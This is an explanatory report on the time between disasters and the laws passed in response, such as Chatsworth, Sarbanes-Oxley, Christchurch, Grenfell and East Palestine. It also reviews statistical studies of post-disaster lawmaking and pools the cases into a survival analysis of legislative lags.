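Laws came fastest after shootings and one train collision. New South Wales tightened its gun laws ten days after the Bondi Beach attack, New Zealand banned most semi-automatic weapons 27 days after the Christchurch mosque shootings, and the US enacted a rail safety law 34 days after a train collision in Los Angeles. Britain took almost five years to pass its main building safety law after the Grenfell Tower fire. Congress has not passed a rail safety law in response to the February 2023 derailment in East Palestine, Ohio.

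### Transport crashes

On September 12, 2008, a commuter train ran a red signal in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. President George W. Bush signed the Rail Safety Improvement Act on October 16. It gave railroads until the end of 2015 to install positive train control, a system that automatically stops a train that is speeding or entering track it has no permission to use.

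Congress had done most of the work before the collision. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Railroad Safety Programs* records that the House passed its version in October 2007 and the Senate passed another on August 1, 2008, six weeks before the crash. A deadline for train control was already under discussion, and the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, had been asking for such a system for 30 years. The two chambers still had to agree on one text, and the House approved a merged version twelve days after the collision. According to the Los Angeles Times' *President signs rail safety act*, legislators also toughened the bill after the crash. The 34 days therefore show only how fast Congress can finish a bill it has already drafted.

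Railroads took much longer to comply. *Positive Train Control* (2015), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that most railroads expected to miss the deadline at the end of 2015. On October 29, 2015, a new law moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and required the U.S. Department of Transportation to give railroads that met certain conditions up to two more years. The last railroads therefore had twelve years to install the system.

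The law that followed the Colgan Air crash took 17.6 months, and specialists immediately criticized its best-known requirement, that airline pilots have at least 1,500 hours of flying time. New copilots had previously needed 250. *Counting the Hours* (Werfelman, 2010) reported that the copilot of the plane that crashed had 2,244 hours at the time of the crash, although she had fewer than 1,500 when Colgan hired her. The head of the FAA had told Congress in February 2010 that adding hours without regard to their quality was the wrong method. Airlines and the main pilots' union preferred a lower minimum with better training, and JetBlue called any such threshold an "unsound, arbitrary guess." The law gave the FAA some room to count academic training toward the total.

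Congress was slower after the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people. The first plane crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and the second in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019. Regulators then grounded the model for 20 months. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law on December 27, 2020, 26.0 months after the first crash and 21.6 months after the second, which drew far more American attention.

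No bill was ready, and a law signed 24 days before the first crash had directed the FAA to approve new aircraft faster, partly by letting manufacturers' employees do more of the checking. Elias (2021), in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, notes that the 2020 act repealed two of that law's main provisions. The act also made it illegal to put undue pressure on those employees. Legislators waited for several investigations to finish, then attached the act to a year-end spending bill, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Comprehensive Aircraft Certification Reform Legislation Advances to President’s Desk*.

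Congress had to change even this slower law. It barred the FAA from approving new airliners after December 27, 2022, unless they had a modern cockpit alert system, and two new versions of the 737 MAX were not going to be approved in time. That month, Congress waived the deadline for them in return for safety upgrades to the whole 737 MAX family, according to Fox Business' *Congress includes waiver for Boeing's new 737 MAX jets*.

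### Two transport bills still waiting in late 2026

The East Palestine derailment has gone longer without a law than any other transport case here. On February 3, 2023, a wheel bearing overheated on a Norfolk Southern freight train and 38 cars derailed, 11 of them carrying hazardous materials. Days later, officials burned off the contents of five tank cars. Senators from both parties introduced a rail safety bill within a month. Congress held numerous hearings, but the bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025, as Progressive Railroading's *Rail safety a top concern at House subcommittee hearing* reported.

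The bill came back more because of elections than because of the derailment. President Trump endorsed it in May 2026 while seeking union support for Republicans in the midterm elections, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026). A House committee then voted 54 to 11 to add it to a large transportation bill, which the committee approved 62 to 2. The rail bill would require two-person crews, which unions want and railroads oppose. The Association of American Railroads (2026) objected that many of the provisions had nothing to do with the causes of accidents like East Palestine.

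The transportation bill looked like a good place to add rail safety rules because the existing law was due to expire on September 30. But Congress can extend an expiring law without changing it. In July a Senate committee chair, Shelley Moore Capito, was leaning against attaching rail safety to an extension (Ogozalek and Marquette, 2026, *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language*). Congress then passed an extension to December 11, according to *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026), from APTA's newsletter for public transit agencies.

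On November 21, 2026, 45.6 months after the derailment, there was still no rail safety law. Democrats had won the Senate that month, and Maria Cantwell, who is about to lead its commerce committee again, called the rail bill "absolutely" a priority (Datoc and Sivak 2026, *Rail safety legislation within reach for Senate Democrats*). Legislators will probably write the next long-term transportation bill in 2027, and Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, wants them to discard the current text. If a rail safety law passes then, it will be hard to attribute it to a window that opened in February 2023.

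The bill that followed the mid-air collision over Washington is much closer to passing. On January 29, 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Most aircraft in busy airspace must broadcast their position using equipment called ADS-B Out. Few have to carry ADS-B In, which shows pilots the positions of those aircraft. Before the collision, the NTSB had recommended requiring ADS-B In.

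The Senate passed its ROTOR Act unanimously in December 2025, and the House passed a different bill, the ALERT Act, in April 2026. The chambers disagreed largely about the armed forces. On November 17, negotiators announced an agreement on civil aircraft that left the military provisions open (Walsh 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). They announced a final text on December 7, 22.2 months after the collision. It requires ADS-B In by the end of 2031 and ends the military's exemption from broadcasting on routine flights (Senate Commerce Committee 2026, *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*).

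The bill was not yet law at that date. Walsh (2026) reported in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* that both chambers expected to vote on it in a year-end package. They have until this Congress ends in early January to pass it.

### Financial collapses

Enron, an energy trading company that had hidden its debts in off-the-books partnerships, filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001. President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on July 30, 2002, 7.9 months later. The act created a board to oversee auditors and made executives personally certify their companies' accounts. It also required outside auditors to check each company's internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud.

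Congress moved fastest at the end. The House had passed a fairly mild bill in April, and a stronger one by Senator Paul Sarbanes had cleared its committee on June 18, but its future was uncertain. On June 25 the phone company WorldCom admitted that it had misreported $3.8 billion in expenses. The Senate passed the Sarbanes bill by 97 to 0 three weeks later, and the president signed the final version 35 days after the WorldCom news. The lag after Chatsworth was almost the same, and in both cases Congress was already about halfway through the work when the event happened.

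The law professor Roberta Romano argued in 2005 that Congress had adopted the act's corporate governance rules in a hurry, that reformers had been promoting them for years, and that research gave little reason to expect them to work. Companies complained mostly about the cost of the internal-controls audits. The new board replaced its auditing standard with a simpler one in 2007. In 2010 Congress exempted small companies from the audits, and in 2012 it exempted newly listed ones for up to five years. It has kept the rest of the act largely intact.

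The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on September 15, 2008. Congress approved $700 billion in relief for the banks within 18 days. The Dodd-Frank Act, which changed how the government regulates banks, became law on July 21, 2010, 22.1 months after the failure. No complete bill existed in 2008, although the proposal for the act's consumer finance agency dated from 2007. A new president took office in January 2009, and his Treasury Department published its plan that June. In the Senate, the act got exactly the 60 votes it needed to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block most bills.

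Dodd-Frank left much of its detail to regulators, who did not finish the Volcker rule, which limits banks' trading for their own profit, until December 2013. Critics thought the act was too burdensome for medium-sized banks, and in May 2018 Congress passed a law raising the size at which the strictest supervision automatically applied from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. The same law introduced the free credit freezes that followed the Equifax breach.

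Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets when it failed on March 10, 2023, after depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day. A Federal Reserve review that April blamed the bank's managers and the weaker supervision that followed the 2018 law. Congress passed no law in response that term. In June a Senate committee voted 21 to 2 for a bill to let regulators recover pay from the executives of failed banks, but the full Senate never voted on it, and it expired on January 3, 2025.

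Regulators had guaranteed all of the bank's deposits within two days. That probably stopped a wider panic, but it also removed the main reason for Congress to act. In July 2023, regulators proposed higher capital requirements for large banks. After heavy lobbying, the Federal Reserve official in charge offered in September 2024 to cut the planned increase by about half.

### September 11 and the Patriot Act

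President Bush signed the Patriot Act on October 26, 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. His administration had sent Congress a draft that reused older proposals eight days after the attacks. The House Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a more cautious version, but House leaders replaced it with a new text and held the vote the same day. Only one senator voted against the final bill.

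The Patriot Act is the clearest case of a rushed law that legislators later reconsidered, partly because they had set many of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. They renewed most of those powers in 2006. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the government was using one section of the act to collect records of almost all Americans' phone calls. Congress ended that program in June 2015. The last three temporary powers lapsed in March 2020, when the House and Senate could not agree on how to renew them.

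### Mass shootings

Two shootings in 1996 led to strict gun laws in different ways. On March 13, a man killed 16 children and their teacher at a school in Dunblane, Scotland. On April 28, another man killed 35 people at Port Arthur, a historic site in Tasmania, Australia.

Australia's states control gun law, so the prime minister, John Howard, needed their agreement. All of them accepted a national plan on May 10, 1996, twelve days after the Port Arthur shooting. The plan banned most semi-automatic rifles and required owners to register every gun. Experts and police ministers had been discussing uniform laws for years. Howard had won a large majority eight weeks before the shooting, and he threatened a referendum to take over the states' powers over guns. Tasmania passed its act in August, about four months after the attack, and the federal government bought back roughly 650,000 guns.

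Britain took longer than Australia, even though its government had a majority in a single national parliament, because it waited for a judge's inquiry. Parliament banned most handguns on February 27, 1997, 11.5 months after the Dunblane shooting, and a new Labour government banned the rest that November. The ban was so broad that British pistol shooters had to train abroad, and ministers had to make a special exception for the 2012 Olympics.

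New Zealand moved faster than either country. On March 15, 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. Parliament passed a ban on most semi-automatic weapons by 119 to 1 on April 10, and it became law the next day. Opponents could not block the ban because Parliament has a single chamber and the main opposition party supported it. An official review had recommended similar restrictions in 1997. The public had only days to comment on the bill. Parliament needed a second act, in June 2020, to create a gun register.

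The shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, where a gunman killed 20 children and six staff on December 14, 2012, led to no federal gun law. The main proposal, to require background checks for sales at gun shows and online, got 54 votes in the U.S. Senate on April 17, 2013, six short of the 60 it needed.

Several states did act. A study of state gun bills found that legislatures tend to introduce more of them after a mass shooting, and New York passed a law 32 days after the Sandy Hook shooting. Governor Andrew Cuomo had waived the usual three-day wait before a vote. The law limited magazines to seven rounds, but manufacturers made hardly any of that size, so legislators had to let owners keep ten-round magazines. A federal judge struck down the seven-round limit within the year.

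President Biden signed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act 32 days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas, on May 24, 2022. The law added checks on gun buyers under 21, extended a gun ban to more people convicted of domestic violence, and paid for mental health services. The window may have opened ten days before Uvalde, when a racist attack on a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, killed ten people.

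The Sandy Hook and Uvalde shootings were very similar, and the bills that followed both faced the Senate's 60-vote rule. The main difference was the scope of the bills. In 2022 the negotiators left out universal background checks, and 15 Republican senators voted yes. The mine safety bills of 2006 and 2010 also differed in scope.

On December 14, 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney. New South Wales recalled its parliament and passed a law on December 24 that limits most owners to four guns. The same law let police restrict protests for up to three months after a terrorist attack, and civil liberties groups objected to putting both subjects into one hurried bill. Australia's federal parliament passed its own laws, including a new gun buyback, on January 20, 2026, after the government dropped a proposed offense of inciting racial hatred because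 it did not have enough votes to pass it.

### How an official inquiry changes the lag

On June 14, 2017, a kitchen fire at Grenfell Tower, a public housing block in London, spread up the building's combustible cladding and killed 72 people. The prime minister announced a public inquiry the next day. Ministers also asked an engineer, Judith Hackitt, to review building regulations, and she reported in May 2018 that the whole system was unfit for purpose.

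Parliament took a further four years. Ministers banned combustible cladding on new high-rise homes by regulation in late 2018. They published a draft of the main bill in July 2020, after a general election and during the pandemic. A short Fire Safety Act passed in April 2021, 46.5 months after the fire, and made clear that building owners were responsible for outside walls. The Building Safety Act followed on April 28, 2022, 58.4 months after the fire. It created a regulator for high-rise buildings and made named people responsible for their safety.

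The delay had some benefits. Owners of flats in unsafe buildings campaigned throughout the bill's passage, and in its last months ministers added legal limits on what these owners would have to pay for repairs. But the act still came before the public inquiry finished. The inquiry's final report, in September 2024, recommended further changes, including a single regulator for the construction industry. Builders have complained that the regulator set up by the act takes far longer than its twelve-week target to approve high-rise projects.

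Times in this table are in months. For September 11, the table uses the intelligence reform act that followed the national commission's report, not the Patriot Act.

| Event | From event to report | From report to law |
|---|---|---|
| Dunblane | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| Colgan Air | 11.7 | 5.9 |
| Grenfell (Hackitt review) | 11.1 | 47.4 |
| September 11 | 34.3 | 4.9 |

Three of the four laws came within six months of the report, including one whose report came out almost three years after the attack. A report gives journalists a new story and legislators a list of things to do, so it may reopen a window that had closed. Opponents also can no longer argue for waiting until the report is finished, as they did after Upper Big Branch and Deepwater Horizon.

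But all four events in the table led to laws, so they make inquiries look more effective than they are. The president's commission on Deepwater Horizon reported in January 2011, and Congress never passed its main recommendations on drilling safety. Governments also tend to order inquiries when the causes are complicated, and complicated causes would slow down a law anyway. Other inquiries finished too late to affect the lag. The commission on the 2008 financial crisis reported six months after Dodd-Frank became law, and New Zealand's inquiry into Christchurch reported 20 months after the gun ban.

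The inquiry into the Dunblane shooting seems to have affected the timing of the law more than its content. The judge, Lord Cullen, suggested safer ways to keep handguns, such as storing them in clubs with a part removed, but ministers went further and banned most of them. Without the inquiry, they might have acted in the summer of 1996, as Australia did.

### The cases side by side

Congress or an American president dealt with each event in the table unless another country is named. Britain, New Zealand and Australia have parliamentary systems, in which the government normally controls at least one chamber. As before, where no binding law followed, the number in brackets is the time to the last action or observation.

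| Event | Date known | Responding law or last action | Lag in months | Ready bill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunblane (Britain) | March 13, 1996 | Ban on most handguns, Feb. 27, 1997 | 11.5 | No |
| Port Arthur (Australia) | April 28, 1996 | Tasmania's Firearms Act, August 1996 | About 4 | Partly: plans for uniform state laws |
| September 11 | Sept. 11, 2001 | Patriot Act, Oct. 26, 2001 | 1.5 | Partly: older surveillance proposals |
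| Enron | Dec. 2, 2001 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, July 30, 2002 | 7.9 | Partly: older governance proposals |
| Chatsworth | Sept. 12, 2008 | Rail Safety Improvement Act, Oct. 16, 2008 | 1.1 | Yes |
| Lehman Brothers | Sept. 15, 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act, July 21, 2010 | 22.1 | Partly: for a consumer agency |
| Colgan Air | Feb. 12, 2009 | Pilot-safety law, Aug. 1, 2010 | 17.6 | No |
| Sandy Hook | Dec. 14, 2012 | Background checks defeated in the Senate, April 17, 2013 | None (4.1) | Partly: older background-check bills |
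| Grenfell Tower (Britain) | June 14, 2017 | Building Safety Act, April 28, 2022 | 58.4 (46.5 to the Fire Safety Act) | No |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Oct. 29, 2018 | Aircraft certification law, Dec. 27, 2020 | 26.0 | No |
| Christchurch (New Zealand) | March 15, 2019 | Semi-automatic ban, April 11, 2019 | 0.9 | Partly: a 1997 review |
| Uvalde | May 24, 2022 | Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, June 25, 2022 | 1.1 | Partly: the domestic violence provision |
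| East Palestine | Feb. 3, 2023 | No law by Nov. 21, 2026 | None (45.6) | Partly: older bills on crew size |
| Silicon Valley Bank | March 10, 2023 | Bill on executives' pay died, Jan. 3, 2025 | None (21.8) | No |
| Washington collision | Jan. 29, 2025 | Final text agreed, Dec. 7, 2026; not yet law | None (22.2) | No, only an NTSB recommendation |
| Bondi Beach (New South Wales) | Dec. 14, 2025 | Gun limits passed, Dec. 24, 2025 | 0.3 | No |
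| Bondi Beach (Australia, federal) | Dec. 14, 2025 | Gun and hate-crime laws passed, Jan. 20, 2026 | 1.2 | No |

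## What do statistical studies find about disasters and lawmaking?

Laws followed many of the disasters in the case histories, but the histories can't show how many of those laws would have passed anyway. Economists and political scientists have tried to find out by comparing legislators, states or countries that had just experienced a disaster with others that had not. Disasters lead to more bills, but the evidence that they change how legislators vote or produce more protective laws is much weaker.

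### Votes in Congress after five industrial disasters

*Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?* (Kahn 2007) examines how US House members voted after Love Canal, Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez* spill. It uses 380 environmental votes between 1973 and 2002 that the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, selected as the most important. The group also judges which side of each vote was better for the environment. Kahn classified 15 of the votes as responses to one of the five disasters, counting only votes held soon afterward.

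Kahn then compared each member's record on the 15 post-disaster votes with the same member's record on other environmental votes in the same year. The average member took the pro-environment side 5.4 percentage points less often on the post-disaster votes, the opposite of what we would expect if disasters made members more willing to regulate. Members usually missed 9.8 percent of votes, and they were 2.1 points more likely to miss a post-disaster vote. Kahn suggests that some opponents of regulation stayed away so that rivals could not use the vote against them at the next election.

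The bills themselves were probably different. The average sponsor of an ordinary bill took the pro-environment side 57 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the average sponsor of a post-disaster bill. In data ending in 1998, controlling for the sponsor's record shrank the gap between the two kinds of bill from 3.3 points to 0.7, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Environmentalists seem to have used the disasters to ask for more than usual, and their colleagues did not agree.

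The votes after Three Mile Island fit this explanation. In June 1979 the House voted 235 to 147 against an amendment to stop new plants from operating in states without an approved evacuation plan. In November it voted 254 to 135 against a six-month halt to construction permits. The emergency planning provision that became law in 1980 was milder than either proposal.

The effect also varied widely by disaster and by campaign funding. Members were 15 points more likely to take the pro-environment side on Love Canal bills than on other environmental bills in the same year, but 27 points less likely on Chernobyl bills. A member who received nothing from corporations was 5.7 points more likely to vote for the environment after a disaster, but each additional 10 percent of contributions that came from corporations lowered the likelihood by 7.5 points.

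Kahn also compared two House votes on nearly the same question, whether to make the nuclear industry liable for more of the damage from an accident. The first was in 1975, before either nuclear accident, and the second was in 1987, after both. Of the 129 members who voted both times, 25 switched from supporting higher liability to opposing it, and only five switched the other way.

These results are weaker than the size of the data suggests. The 380 votes produce up to 165,000 individual choices, but only 15 of the votes followed a disaster, and members tend to vote together on any one bill. The League's list also omits measures that nearly everyone supports. After Three Mile Island, for example, the House voted 350 to 10 to spend more on training nuclear inspectors, and that vote is not in the data. If a disaster makes some measures too popular to oppose, Kahn's method would miss the disaster's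 largest effect. The sample also leaves out disasters that drew no legislative response.

### State gun laws after mass shootings

Mass shootings are better suited to a statistical test because there are more of them and their timing is close to random. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) collected 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws from all fifty states between 1990 and 2014. They matched these to 169 shootings in which an attacker killed at least four people, excluding shootings connected to gangs or other crimes and most killings within families.

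Researchers compared the change in a state's gun bills after a shooting with the change over the same period in states without one. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of anything that affected all states at once, such as a national election, and of lasting differences between states, such as some always passing more gun laws.

A state's legislators introduced about 15 percent more gun bills in the year after a mass shooting, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Each additional death increased the number of bills by about 2.3 percent. By a rough estimate, it would take 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides to prompt as many bills as one death in a mass shooting.

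Luca and colleagues found good evidence that shootings cause states to introduce more gun bills. Of the 32 economic, social and policy factors they checked, only unemployment predicted where a shooting would happen, and states with higher unemployment introduced fewer gun bills. When they assigned made-up shootings to states at random, the effect on bills disappeared.

The effect on laws is less clear. The number of gun laws of all kinds rose by about 9 percent after a shooting, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from no change. Luca and colleagues paid people to read summaries of the laws and judge whether they loosened or tightened gun restrictions. Republican-controlled legislatures passed about 115 percent more laws loosening restrictions in the year after a shooting. Florida, for example, allowed more teachers to carry guns in the year after the Parkland school shooting. Democratic-controlled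 legislatures showed no significant change, and neither did the number of laws tightening restrictions.

A legislative window can open for either side of a dispute. Mass shootings drew attention to guns, and the legislators who controlled the agenda used that attention to pass laws they already favored. Luca and colleagues point out that Republican voters were more likely than Democratic voters to write letters or give money over gun policy during these years.

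The finding about tighter laws is weaker than the finding about bills. Two readers agreed on how to classify only 52 percent of the laws, so the analysis of direction uses only the 37 percent that both called tightening or loosening. Tightening laws became significantly more common after shootings that killed ten or more people, under both parties, but that result depends on 11 cases.

The method also misses national effects. New York passed a gun law after Sandy Hook, but a comparison between states treats New York as a state without a shooting, which makes Connecticut's response look smaller. Luca and colleagues found no significant effect on neighboring states in general, but they say their method could understate the total effect of the most widely covered shootings.

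Chen and Kappelman (2026), in *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, tested whether individual state legislators change their positions on gun policy after a mass shooting. They scored 14,585 legislators using votes from 2011 to 2022 and followed 90 whose districts had a mass shooting. On average, the positions of those 90 did not measurably change. With so few legislators, the study could have missed a small shift, but it rules out an average change larger than about a fifth of the usual spread between legislators.

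Chen and Kappelman also interviewed five California legislators whose districts had experienced shootings. One Republican said party leaders had warned that speaking about gun control would "cost $1,000,000 per Tweet," meaning the cost of defending the seat at the next election. Chen and Kappelman could not confirm the threat.

The studies of Congress and of the states suggest that a disaster has more effect on which bills legislators consider than on their positions. If so, the laws most likely to pass after a disaster are those that a majority already favored but had not yet taken up. That would help explain why having a bill ready matters so much in the case histories.

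But votes don't fully show whether legislators have changed their positions, because much of the compromise happens while they negotiate the text before voting. For example, the unanimous final votes on the 1990 oil spill law do not show that the House had given way on state law.

### Natural disasters and national policy

Studies that cover many countries mostly look at storms, floods and earthquakes, and they have found little evidence that disasters lead to reform. Nohrstedt and colleagues used progress reports that governments filed under a United Nations agreement on disaster risk. Each government graded itself from 1 to 5 on 22 tasks, such as setting up early warning systems. The study compared grades from 2007–2011 with grades from 2011–2015 to see whether countries with worse disasters in the first period improved more.

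The study measured each country's disasters against its own history, because a flood that is ordinary in Bangladesh might be a shock elsewhere. The grades rose in 63 of the 85 countries, but countries with unusually frequent or severe disasters generally improved slightly less than the others. The result was much the same with a ten-year or a forty-year baseline.

Countries with similar experiences also responded very differently. Chile and Japan both had economic losses several times their thirty-year averages, but Chile's grade rose by 0.85 points, the second-largest improvement, while Japan's did not change. Japan did replace its nuclear regulator after Fukushima, but a grade for broad preparedness can stay level when a country changes the rules for one industry.

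The four-year periods are also too long to reveal a short window. A government that was unusually open to reform for a year and then lost interest could finish the period with the same grade as one that was never open to it. The study is therefore decent evidence against a general, lasting improvement after disasters, but it doesn't show much about whether a brief window opened.

Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026), in *Focusing attention, defocusing policy*, propose that a severe disaster can slow down lawmaking. In their model, a disaster makes voters more worried about the next one, which raises demand for laws to cut greenhouse gas emissions. It also destroys wealth and forces the government to spend money and effort on rebuilding, which makes those laws harder to pursue. When the second effect is stronger, lawmaking falls even though concern has risen. This can happen after especially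 severe disasters because the cost of rebuilding keeps growing, while extra alarm adds less and less to demand for laws.

They illustrate this with eight major windstorms that hit Western Europe in early 1990. Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands had far more weather disasters than usual that year, and the researchers compared them with twelve neighbors. Neither group had passed a law aimed purely at cutting emissions in the 1980s. The neighbors started to pass such laws from 1990, but the four countries passed none until 1997. The earlier version of the paper, *Defocusing disasters?* (2026), puts the average gap between the two groups from 1990 to 2000 at 0.303 laws per country.

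Between 1989 and 1991, public concern about global warming rose in every country with survey data, and it tended to rise most where the storms did the most damage relative to the size of the economy. But the wording of the survey question changed over that period, and the surveys did not cover Finland.

This is thin evidence that disasters slow lawmaking. A gap of 0.303 laws per country is little more than one law across the four countries combined. When the researchers used a looser definition of an extreme year, which added Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Norway to the affected group, the effect was no longer statistically significant. When they reran the analysis as if the storms had happened in 1991 or 1992, they got almost the same estimate, so the gap can't be attributed to the storms in particular. The extra damage averaged about 0.12 percent of GDP a year, which seems too little to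 keep four wealthy governments from passing an emissions law for seven years. Galanis and colleagues call the comparison an illustration, not a test of the model.

Some countries may also respond to disasters even if the average effect across countries is small. *Political Cleavages and Changing Exposure to Global Warming* (2025) analyzed 155 countries from 1990 to 2020 and found that only governments in places facing the greatest future climate damage passed emissions laws after disasters. A window may therefore open mainly where politicians expect the same harm to return.

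### Would industrial accidents be different?

One good reason not to apply the findings about natural disasters directly to industrial accidents is that a company is usually responsible for an accident. Kahn argues that people tend to blame industrial disasters on company greed, and that companies may accept new rules to protect their reputations. No company is to blame for a hurricane, although people may partly blame builders or local officials for weak houses.

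Oil spill laws also address the harm more directly than emissions laws do. A law requiring double hulls makes the next tanker spill less likely, and the country that passes it gets most of the benefit, whereas a law that cuts one country's emissions does almost nothing to prevent that country's next storm. Galanis and colleagues cite research on 15 local responses to extreme weather, in which officials mostly managed flood or storm risk and seldom proposed emissions cuts. A study that counts only emissions laws could therefore miss governments that responded by building flood defenses.

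Most industrial accidents have little effect on public budgets, and the company often pays for much of the cleanup, so the rebuilding cost at the center of Galanis and colleagues' model would be small. A pandemic or a banking collapse is more like a storm because it takes up the government's money and time, as Covid-19 did.

Birkland concluded in 2006, as Galanis and colleagues note, that governments learn less reliably from natural disasters than from man-made ones. But an industrial accident threatens an industry that can pay lobbyists and donate to campaigns, and Kahn's results on corporate contributions suggest that this matters. None of the studies covered here compares the two kinds of disaster directly, so the difference is plausible but unmeasured.

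### How quickly attention fades

The studies are more consistent about the decline in attention. Kahn's monthly count of *New York Times* articles about the disasters fell to zero within three years. Three Mile Island came up 52 times in congressional hearings in 1979 and 1980 but only three times in 1987 and 1988, even though the Chernobyl accident had happened in 1986.

The American laws that responded to these disasters all passed before the coverage ended. This does not prove that the laws depended on the coverage, because hearings and votes on a bill are news and can keep a disaster in the papers.

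Luca and colleagues added up the gun-related news on the three main television networks in the ten days after each shooting. Each extra hour of coverage was associated with 13 percent more gun bills the following year in the state where the shooting happened. However, deadlier shootings also get more coverage, so it is hard to separate the effect of the news from the effect of the deaths.

State legislators usually can't act on that attention right away, because they often have to wait for the next session to introduce a bill. Luca and colleagues therefore measured the response by calendar year. They found that the effect lasts into the year after a shooting, but they did not establish when it ends.

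Disasters also draw attention away from other issues. The American Economic Association's *Under the cover of disaster* (2025) describes a study by Ethan Kaplan, Jörg Spenkuch and Haishan Yuan of more than 1,500 bills in Congress between 2005 and 2017. In the three days before a natural disaster, House members sided with the interest groups that had funded their campaigns about 80 percent of the time. That share rose to about 86 percent in the three days starting with the disaster, then returned to normal. Television coverage of politics fell during the same three days.

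Most of these bills had nothing to do with the disasters, so the three days are not a legislative window in the sense used here. But the result shows legislators' votes changing with public scrutiny almost from day to day. Industry might regain influence over a safety bill as news coverage fades, though Kaplan and colleagues did not test that.

Public support for precautions seems to last longer than news coverage. Hurricane Dorian struck the Bahamas in September 2019, left about 370 people dead or missing, and damaged or destroyed about 13,000 homes. Researchers began new surveys within weeks and compared them with one from 2014. The surveys asked whether building safer homes should take priority over avoiding higher costs. Those after the storm also asked whether the government should spend more on enforcing building codes, even at the expense of other programs. The table gives the results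 from *Support for Disaster Risk Reduction (DRR) Policies in the Bahamas* (Levitt 2020), which was presented at a conference. The last column is an average score, converted from a seven-point scale.

| When | Put safer construction ahead of cost | Support for spending on enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26% | Not asked |
| 5 weeks after the storm | 62% | 75% |
| 15 weeks after | 49% | 66% |
| 40 weeks after | 53% | 74% |

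About a third of the increase in support for safer construction had disappeared by week 15, but the rest remained at week 40. Levitt tentatively concluded at the time that windows probably last weeks or months rather than years. But in later surveys, support stayed above its earlier level for nearly two years after the storm (Levitt and Olson, *Public Support for Disaster Risk Reduction*, 2025).

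Part of that persistence may be due to the pandemic. Support rose again in 2020, when people in the Bahamas were worried about Covid-19, and those who expected another pandemic were also more likely to expect another storm. According to the project's summary of its findings, Florida International University's *Public Support for Disaster Risk Reduction Policies in the Bahamas*, the pandemic may have indirectly contributed to the renewed support for building codes. The only survey before Dorian was five years old when the storm arrived, so some of the increase could have come before the storm.

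The Bahamas study has an advantage over most research on disasters because it began before anyone knew whether the storm would lead to reform. But it measured public opinion, and nearly two years of higher support would be only one of the conditions for a law.

The belief that better enforcement would have prevented the damage strongly predicted support for stricter codes, while personal loss did not. That belief weakened over time. If the same is true of other disasters, public support for a law passed in response may depend less on how much harm people suffered than on whether they still think a law could have prevented it.

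## Do the cases share a fixed window length?

The cases do not share a fixed window length. New South Wales passed its gun law ten days after the Bondi Beach shooting, while the British Parliament took almost seven years to legislate after thalidomide, and there is no point in between at which laws stopped passing. The median time from event to law was 8.5 months. Including the events that led to no law raises the median to almost 14 months.

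### Pooling the four tables

These figures are an original calculation from the four sector tables. A case is one legislature's response to one event, so thalidomide, ChoicePoint and Bondi Beach each count as two. The calculation counts only statutes, so it leaves out the six international responses, such as the Chernobyl conventions and the Pandemic Agreement. It keeps the European directive that followed Seveso, which member states had to write into their own laws. Where a legislature passed several laws, the lag is the time to the first, which is 46.5 months for Grenfell.

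That leaves 41 cases from 38 events, and 33 of the cases led to a law. Congress abandoned its bills in four cases: Upper Big Branch, Deepwater Horizon, Sandy Hook and Silicon Valley Bank. The other four are unresolved, including the ChoicePoint breach (at the federal level), the East Palestine derailment and the *Argo Merchant*. The *Argo Merchant* bill died in 1978 but came back in every later Congress, so the calculation follows it until the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

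Congress may soon pass a law in response to the fourth unresolved case, the Washington mid-air collision, possibly as part of a government funding bill, according to the Associated Press' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026). If it does, the lag will be about 23 months.

| Months after the event | Laws in this period | Average monthly chance of a law | Cases still without a law at the end |
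|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 13 | 6.6% | 68% |
| 6–12 | 6 | 4.4% | 54% |
| 12–18 | 6 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 18–24 | 2 | 2.8% | 34% |
| 24–36 | 3 | 3.3% | 26% |
| 36–84 | 3 | 1.5% | 16% |

The monthly chance is the number of laws passed in a period divided by the total months that undecided cases spent in it. The last column is the survival curve, which treats abandonment as a competing event. It reaches 50 percent at month 13.8.

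Of the 33 laws, 39 percent were enacted within 6 months of the disaster, 58 percent within 12, 82 percent within 24 and 91 percent within 36. A forecaster should expect lower shares after a new disaster, because these figures exclude cases without a law. Of all 41 cases, 46 percent had a law within a year. Including the international responses would raise the median time for enacted measures from 8.5 months to 10.3.

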